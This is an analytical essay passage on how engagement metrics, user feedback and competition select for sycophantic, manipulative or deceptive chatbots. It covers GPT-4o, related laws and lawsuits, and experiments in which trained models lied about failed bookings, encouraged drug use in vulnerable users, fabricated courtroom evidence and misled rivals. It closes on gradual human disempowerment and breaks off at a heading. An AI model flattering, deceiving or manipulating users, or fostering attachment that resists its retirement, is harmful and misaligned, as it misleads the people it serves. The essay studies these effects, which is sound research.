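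OpenAI described its aims differently in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It said that it cared whether people had done what they came for, that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It also introduced break reminders. But OpenAI said that it monitors whether people come back each day, week or month, and takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

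The statement and the investigation agree on this point. Return visits are a better proxy for usefulness than minutes spent, because someone who gets a good answer in two minutes may come back tomorrow. But someone who has come to depend on the chatbot for reassurance may also come back, and the company would count both visits as successes. OpenAI would need another measure to distinguish the two users, and it said in August that it was still improving how it measured long-term usefulness. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

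### Whether the company was the planner

A critic could object that this case did have a planner, OpenAI. Its staff chose the reward signals and the measures of success, and its managers released HH despite a warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. On this view, the sycophantic update was an ordinary business decision, and talk of selection only helps the company avoid blame.

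The critic is right that people planned a good deal of this, but nothing in either account suggests that anyone chose flattery as an aim, let alone delusion. The company's own rules discouraged flattery, and it withdrew its best-scoring version within days. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT*, OpenAI denies intentionally tuning the model for engagement. Even if a court rejected that denial, wanting people to return is different from deciding to flatter them. The company wanted growth, and flattery emerged from its training and tests as a way to get it.

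Philosophers have long asked whether a company itself can plan, or only the people in it. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has representations of how things are and motivations about how things should be, and it can act on those representations to satisfy those motivations. A company can meet these conditions through its reports, targets and procedures, even as its staff come and go.

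List and Pettit also argue that a group's views can't always be a simple tally of its members' views. Suppose three managers agree that they should release an update only if the metrics are reliable and the results are good.

| | Are the metrics reliable? | Are the results good? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
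| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three managers oppose the update, so they reject it if they vote directly on the release, but they release it if they vote on the two reasons and act on the result. A group that wants to be consistent must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. Nothing suggests that OpenAI voted like this, but the example shows how a firm can deliberately do something that few people in it favour.

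By these criteria, a company that pursues growth is a planner with respect to growth. It would also pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, because OpenAI would presumably not have released HH if it had driven users away in the A/B tests.

It is less clear that the company was a planner with respect to flattery. A planner, unlike a selection process, can change course on a warning alone, before any new scores arrive. The April release came close to a test of this. OpenAI's Model Behavior team described the problem beforehand, and the company went ahead because the scores were good. A selection process would have done much the same, although a planner might also have wrongly judged the evidence for the warning too weak. The only evident planner was aiming at something other than flattery, which makes the update a poor example of harm with no planner at all.

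OpenAI is still responsible for the update. List and Pettit hold that a group can be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and has control over what it does. OpenAI could have withheld the update and had access to its testers' doubts, and the rollback showed that it had control. List and Pettit also want to hold companies responsible because blaming only individuals can leave some of the responsibility unassigned. One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution failed because the fault could not be attributed to any sufficiently senior person.

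### The model that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Altman promised to restore the model for paying customers. According to Futurism, he called the sudden removal a mistake and said people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February, 190 days after the first removal.

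This can be described as selection. OpenAI retires models regularly. If people become more attached to some models than others, and protest loudly enough to delay those models' retirement, the models that stay in service will tend to be the ones people are most attached to. The flattery and warmth would then count as influence-seeking behaviour, meaning behaviour that tends to increase a system's own power or spread, even though no model had tried to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safe successive GPT models are for vulnerable users, mentions one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. A sycophantic model would also help a user write a petition against its retirement, as it would with any other project the user cared about.

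The traits may also have lasted longer than the model. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a friendlier personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This resembles generative selection, but the engineers also chose deliberately, knowing which trait they were copying into the new versions and why.

Studies of the protest give only partial support to the idea that attachment saved the model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, such as friendship, and about 13% described dependence on it for work. Many users were angry that the company had taken away their choice, which they might have been about any product. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model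 Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. (A post could have two reasons.)

The protesters were also few. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and neither sample represents ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. When OpenAI announced the retirement, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put this at roughly 100,000 people in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The share was low partly because OpenAI had made another model the default and limited GPT-4o to paying customers. From September 2025, it also moved some sensitive conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user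 had picked.

A more basic difficulty is that companies often bring back popular products. Coca-Cola restored its old recipe in 1985 after customers protested, and people don't treat that as evidence that the drink had influence. OpenAI's managers could see that paying customers were upset, predict that some would leave, and act accordingly. That is enough to explain the return of GPT-4o without selection among models. A single case also can't show that attachment tends to protect models. Showing that would require many retirements and a comparison between models that people loved and models that they merely used.

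The reprieve ended in February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model even though Wu found that posting peaked around then, at a higher level than in the previous August. Some users tried to build their own copies through the API, the service that lets outside programmers use OpenAI's models. Wu notes that a version from November 2024 was still available there months later. But the company had removed the model from its main product, so nobody had lost control of it in the sense relevant here. Users' attachment made withdrawing the model slower and harder, but only a small minority used it, and OpenAI could annoy them without much harm to its business.

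### Harm without intent in law

Legislators have had to decide whether laws against harming people through a system like this should apply only when the company intended the harm. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

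The word "effect" means that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the distortion. The word "purposefully" describes the technique, so it still seems to require some intention. But the Act's preamble suggests otherwise, stating that an intention to cause significant harm isn't necessary. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, extend the ban to systems that learn to manipulate people during training without anyone intending it. They mention learning from human feedback as one way this can happen.

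A second ban in Article 5 also uses the phrase about objective or effect, but doesn't mention purposeful techniques. It covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. A chatbot that encouraged a psychotic user to stop taking medication might fall under it. Ordinary flattery probably wouldn't meet the threshold of significant harm under either ban, even if it kept millions of people subscribed.

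In the United States, the response has mostly come through lawsuits. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the usual claims in such cases: strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breach of consumer protection law.

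These claims treat a company's state of mind differently. Under strict liability for a defective design, a Californian plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits, regardless of what the maker intended or foresaw. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done, so the warning from Model Behavior could matter a great deal. Punitive damages in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud, which gives plaintiffs a reason to allege a plan even when their other claims don't require one. When Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October, it accused OpenAI of a "deliberate and voluntary decision" to release a dangerous product.

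OpenAI disputes the claims. In the case brought by Adam Raine's parents, it argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused the harm (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Its court filings also describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, whereas product liability traditionally applies to products. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, because they concerned specific design features. That case settled before the court reached the merits. As of early 2026, the court in the Raine case had not ruled on duty, defect or causation either (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*).

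Selection makes legal claims about design harder to argue. Plaintiffs commonly point to a safer design the company could have used, but no engineer wrote the line of code that makes a chatbot flatter people. The April update may be easier to argue about than most, because OpenAI identified the reward signals it thought responsible and had an earlier version ready to restore. OpenAI could answer that the restored version was sycophantic too, and that going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

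On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency. The states therefore see a plan behind behaviour that OpenAI attributes to a mistake in training.

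A verdict against social media companies suggests that plaintiffs can win without settling whether software is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to them. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does count software as a product. It also counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were at fault. It covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to any harm GPT-4o caused in 2025.

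## Experiments that reward approval, sales or attention

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. In an experiment, researchers can train two copies of a model with different rewards and keep everything else the same. They can also choose models too simple to plan, as the study that began this line of research did.

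### Short-sighted learners that change their users

If a news site scores its recommendation software by how accurately it predicts clicks, the score will also rise when readers become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how an algorithm can change the inputs it will later receive in this way. An obvious safeguard is to make the software short-sighted by rewarding it only for its immediate result, so that it gains nothing by changing how readers behave later.

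Krueger and colleagues showed that this safeguard can fail if a second selection process surrounds the first. They used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, a program replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as learning speed. Ordinary training is the inner loop, and the copying and replacing is the outer loop.

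In the clearest experiment, each learner repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowered the next round's score by a full point. A learner that always cooperated therefore scored 0 per round, and one that always defected scored −0.5. Each learner was a single number that set how often it defected, and its training counted only the reward for the current round. The learners settled on defecting without the outer loop, but with it and a large population, they often cooperated, giving up points now for more points later.

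The results differed because the inner loop compares moves, while the outer loop compares whole learners. Defecting scores higher than cooperating, whatever the previous move was. But a learner that usually cooperates tends to start each round with an advantage, because it has usually just cooperated. Under these payoffs, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 per round, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. The outer loop therefore copies the first learner, even though each cooperative move scores half a point less than defecting would.

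This happened even when the outer loop acted after every round. An outer loop that adds up rewards over several rounds can also favour cooperation because the total includes the later benefits of earlier moves. Krueger and colleagues tested the two mechanisms separately and found that either could be enough. One test used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each move brings, without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in 80–90% of rounds because its estimates credited cooperative moves with the benefits of the cooperative moves before them.

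The researchers then simulated a news site. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. With the outer loop, the software's predictions improved faster, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left. Readers would have changed somewhat even without the outer loop, because the researchers built that into the simulation. The outer loop increased the change only among learners with accuracy above 60%.

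None of these learners could plan. A single number can't hold a prediction about the next round, and the news software was a small network that only predicted the next click. The experiments therefore show that selection can produce something that looks like investment in a system with no foresight. Early losses often stop selection from reaching such behaviour, but they matter less when the outer loop selects learners by results that come after those losses. A company that trains its chatbot one reply at a time, but chooses between finished versions by how many users return, also runs an outer loop. It may be a weak one, since the effect grew with population size and a company usually compares only a few versions.

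As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited the next one to arrive. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### Thumbs-ups from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the question in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of short conversations, they trained the chatbot to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated replies less likely, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

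The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble. In the first, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they didn't see the failure. In the third, users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

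Harmful behaviour appeared in all four situations within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the drawbacks of harmful acts users were considering. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

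At first, every simulated user gave high ratings to such replies. This is plausible for the failed bookings, which users could not see, but not for people seeking help with addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when that share was only 2%, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It told the groups apart by background details, such as signs that a user was gullible. The result also held when the details did not mention gullibility.

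Such a small share is enough because the best reply to one user doesn't depend on what other users reward. The formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning also applies to each message separately. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it gets the highest total reward by treating them differently. The harm also becomes harder to find. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed even when all users rewarded harmful replies, and they didn't change when only 2% did.

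The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking more often. With the most rewarding behaviour filtered out, training then reinforced the next most rewarding one that the filter allowed.

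These experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of the situations was unrealistic because simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, whereas real people were less so. In conversations with real people, sycophancy from one side predicted more of it from the other in the next turn. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily people approve of a reply and miss how sycophancy escalates in real conversations.

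Later simulations support Williams and colleagues only weakly. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on its conversations with simulated users, 10% of whom were biased, and report that it became significantly less honest. But one of their tests for deception gave erratic results elsewhere in the paper. A model's deception rate fell from about 26% to 21% when bad medical advice made up 5% of its training data, but rose to 31% when it made up 30%.

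The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts each. The version with a small weight on the "Love" reward received 9.7% more hearts than the version without that reward, and the version with three times that weight received 28% more.

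The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When the reward for hearts was too strong, it also began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use the heart reaction to end a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one. Trial and error in training could produce this behavior, and nothing about it suggests that the chatbot was thinking ahead.

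The training also did little harm. The version with more hearts scored clearly lower on helpfulness, but the moderate version lost very little. Safety scores fell by about the same amount for both. Han and colleagues also noticed that their prediction model gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal, and they relied on the separate safety reward to correct this. Their experiment shows that companies can reward approval in moderation and get a more cheerful product without the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced. But it could have missed harm to a small group, because the results are averages over all users.

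### Competition for buyers, voters and readers

Companies also train models to beat rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidate biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used another model to check the results for deception and other harms.

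The table shows the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that contained the harm.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
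| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. All this happened even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was 78.

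The figures in the paper's abstract are more dramatic, partly because they are relative increases. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from under 2% of its posts to about 5%. The abstract also pairs results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from the first training method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the second. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

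Real people confirmed the gain in sales, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to produce a six-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style, so a seller who removed the false claims might lose very little.

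Competition didn't always make the models less honest. Llama's posts, for example, became more popular and contained less disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and education instead of life stories, the models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose as before. But election disinformation was unchanged on average, encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, and disinformation on social media fell in three of the four training runs. In Price's equation, the covariance between lying and winning depends on who is judging. El and Zou suggest that real audiences might punish fabrication more, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

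Selection for attention can change political messages without any training. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) used a model of what earns attention on X, Bluesky and Mastodon to choose between rewritten versions of political messages. Rewrites that had to keep strictly to the facts raised the predicted reward a little. Attention-seeking rewrites raised it four to six times as much, but strayed much further from the original meaning. They were more personal and more uncivil, and they more often turned an administrative issue into a moral conflict. Nobody checked whether they were false, so this is evidence of a change in political style, not of disinformation.

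### What the models may have known

These results are compatible with selection alone, but the language models tested can reason about people to some extent. Some may have predicted how their audience would react and chosen their words accordingly.

After training, Williams and colleagues gave one chatbot a hidden space to write out its reasoning before replying. With vulnerable users, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it was often willing to manipulate or deceive them to that end. This reads like planning, but training can't have rewarded the stated plans, because the chatbot learned the harmful replies without writing any reasoning. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it arrives at a reply. Williams and colleagues compare the chatbot's reasoning to the excuses people construct for what they already want to do.

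El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained models only on winning messages, while the second also trained them to predict their audience's comments, which is one of the abilities a planner needs. If the harm depended on predicting the audience, it should have been much worse under the second method. On average the two methods had similar effects, although the results varied by task and model. Training only on winning messages was therefore enough to produce the harm, though the models may already have had some ability to predict their audience.

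The most direct evidence about what knowledge such models contain comes from a simulated courtroom. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small models acted as prosecutors in cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was the change in the juror's belief. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could identify invented claims.

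Before training, one model raised a stubborn juror's belief in guilt from 10% by an average of 49 percentage points, and another raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by an average of 86. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. Wei and colleagues found that fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most associated with success, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument, and the reward did not depend on which kind a model used.

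Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether claims they had invented were true facts about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same fabrications, and they did worse still when asked mid-trial, so some of the false claims were mistakes rather than lies. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

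This makes deliberate deception less likely as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out planning. A prosecutor could plan how to sway a juror without tracking or caring which claims are true. A better test would be to tell the trained model, without training it further, that this juror checks every claim against the record and votes to acquit if any is false, and then see whether it stops inventing evidence.

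Unlike knowledge of what was false, a reward penalty for each dishonest or coercive tactic made a large difference, cutting the number of such tactics by more than half. The models still became about 26–27% more persuasive, but they improved far less than without the penalty. Honesty reduced the gain in persuasiveness more than El and Zou's sales results would suggest, perhaps because a better style helps less when the juror is stubborn and the list of evidence is fixed.

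Competing models can also mislead each other when nobody is training them. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses over a long period, and the researchers did nothing to provoke dishonesty. A classifier judged 12.6% of the agents' 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. There was no selection during these runs, so the behaviour came from the models' earlier training or from how they reasoned about their situation. The agents were more likely to mislead when their stock was low, as a planner might be under pressure. However, more capable models did not mislead more often than weaker ones.

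### Real conversations with Claude

Experiments can't measure how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic.

The researchers considered a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality were false, their value judgments were not really their own, or their actions went against their values. Because someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For beliefs, they looked for cases such as Claude confirming a delusion. For values and actions, they looked for users handing over moral judgments or important personal decisions. A Claude model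 rated each conversation from none to severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

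They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

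The false beliefs usually came from users, who proposed an idea, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on its emphatic agreement. These users were at least partly directing the conversation. In one group of conversations, Claude agreed with users that they were the targets of elaborate conspiracies. Selection for approval would produce exchanges like these, but the study can't show that it did, or whether Claude anticipated the effect on users.

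Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual. Rates also rose within high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

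Users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Those who had apparently adopted false beliefs were also more approving than average, but those who had acted against their values were much less approving. Users can mark a chatbot down for advice they regret, but they won't know to do so for a falsehood they still believe. A company that trained directly on these ratings would therefore select for some of the harm.

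Anthropic's own training signal seems to be less biased towards disempowering replies than users' approval is, though it did little to discourage them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used one of the company's preference models, which score replies during training, to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the pick was disempowering. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, not simply to predict thumbs-ups.

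### From harm to a lasting loss

Even the severe cases in this study are not yet a loss of control in the sense used here, because they concern individuals in particular situations. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop serving people, as more permanent and structural. The effects in the laboratory experiments were even easier to reverse, since the researchers could discard the trained model and return to the original.

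Most of these experiments also stopped once the models had changed, and didn't track how the changed models affected their users and later training. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studied those later effects. An earlier experiment with real people had found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The preference persisted when the researchers paid people for accurate answers. If each company then trains its model on ratings from its own users, the models could drift apart and attract even more one-sided audiences.

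To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues took pairs of identical models and trained one of each pair on simulated ratings from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated ratings from a 90% Republican audience. They then asked both models new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. Depending on the type of model, the two copies disagreed on 12% to 41% of these questions. Random variation in training may account for some of the disagreement, but in every run the average difference matched the audiences' politics. When they combined the two steps in a computer simulation of repeated choice and retraining, the models moved further apart, and so did their audiences.

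Nobody in this loop needs to plan the result. Users choose a chatbot they like and rate its answers, and each company trains on the ratings it receives. Companies would find the drift harder to notice from ratings alone, because the users most likely to object would have gone elsewhere. But the 90% audiences were deliberately more one-sided than those of real chatbots, and political disagreement between models is not in itself a loss of control.

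The companies could also stop the copies from diverging. In a small experiment with a single model, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each audience's ratings with ratings from the whole population. Disagreement between the two copies of the model fell from 32% of questions to 4%.

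## How competition could erode human control without a planner

A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot, and if it refuses, customers, courts and voters can put pressure on it. People would lose control of a society if these ways of correcting mistakes stopped working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to bring it about. Companies pay attention to customers because customers have money, mostly earned by working, and governments need citizens partly for the taxes on those earnings. If AI did the work instead, people would lose much of this influence, and with it their ability to reverse the change.

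### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need their labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
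4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can turn profits into political influence, for example, and political influence into more profit.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to secure what they need to survive.

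Christiano's example of a police force that improves its figures while crime goes unreported illustrates AI pursuing a flawed reward. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might be unable to repair the damage because institutions would no longer depend on them.

The economy is the simplest case. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. A worker can buy a coffee because her employer pays her and because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, even if none of them cares about her welfare.

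Cultures depend on people too, because ideas and habits survive only if people copy them. Harmful ideas can spread, but those that ruined the communities holding them have usually disappeared with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from texts could keep such ideas circulating even after the communities are gone. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people did most of the copying, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small.

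They also acknowledge that the influence people gain from being needed is hard to recognise, because nobody has seen a society without it. This makes their central claim hard to test.

### From automation to taxes and votes

Kulveit and colleagues begin one line of argument with firms replacing workers. They expect AI to make faster and better decisions about things like investment and supplies, so a company that insists on having people check each decision will lose business to companies that don't. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security, few of which have an equivalent for software. And once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

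Workforces can shrink without any employer wanting them to, because firms that use less labour may outlast the rest, as in Alchian's example of rising wages.

In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow during early automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. A healthy labour market is therefore only weak evidence against their argument. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives that evidence more weight. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more joblessness by now, given what AI can do. He conceded that he might have to change his mind if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. Whether that happens would be a better test than the unemployment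 rate, because it concerns who makes the decisions.

The next link is taxation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country earns 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and that it taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. The state collects 26, 69% of it from wages. Now suppose that AI triples the country's income while total wages stay at 60. The state collects 66, only 27% of it from wages. Workers are no poorer on average and the state collects more, but it would lose a smaller share of its revenue by neglecting their health or education.

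Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change relative disempowerment, because people keep or even gain wealth while losing influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The last link is political. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states introduced mass schooling and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. The paper cites rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less. Such a state can tax its citizens lightly and use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

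The comparison with oil states only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, though it still taxes its people heavily. Established institutions may therefore outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. But even an oil state needs officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or quietly fail to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work and to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Others doubt that states could go so far without people. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, for example, reject the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

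An obvious remedy is to tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. People could then keep buying what they want, but they would depend on a state that needed very little from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to politics. People would still have the vote, and the least certain step in the argument is that a state that needs its citizens less would disregard their votes.

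Selection explains automation better than it explains why governments would become less responsive to citizens, because states seldom disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push states towards AI, but a government would become less responsive mostly because its officials had less to gain from meeting citizens' demands.

### The walk to the restaurant

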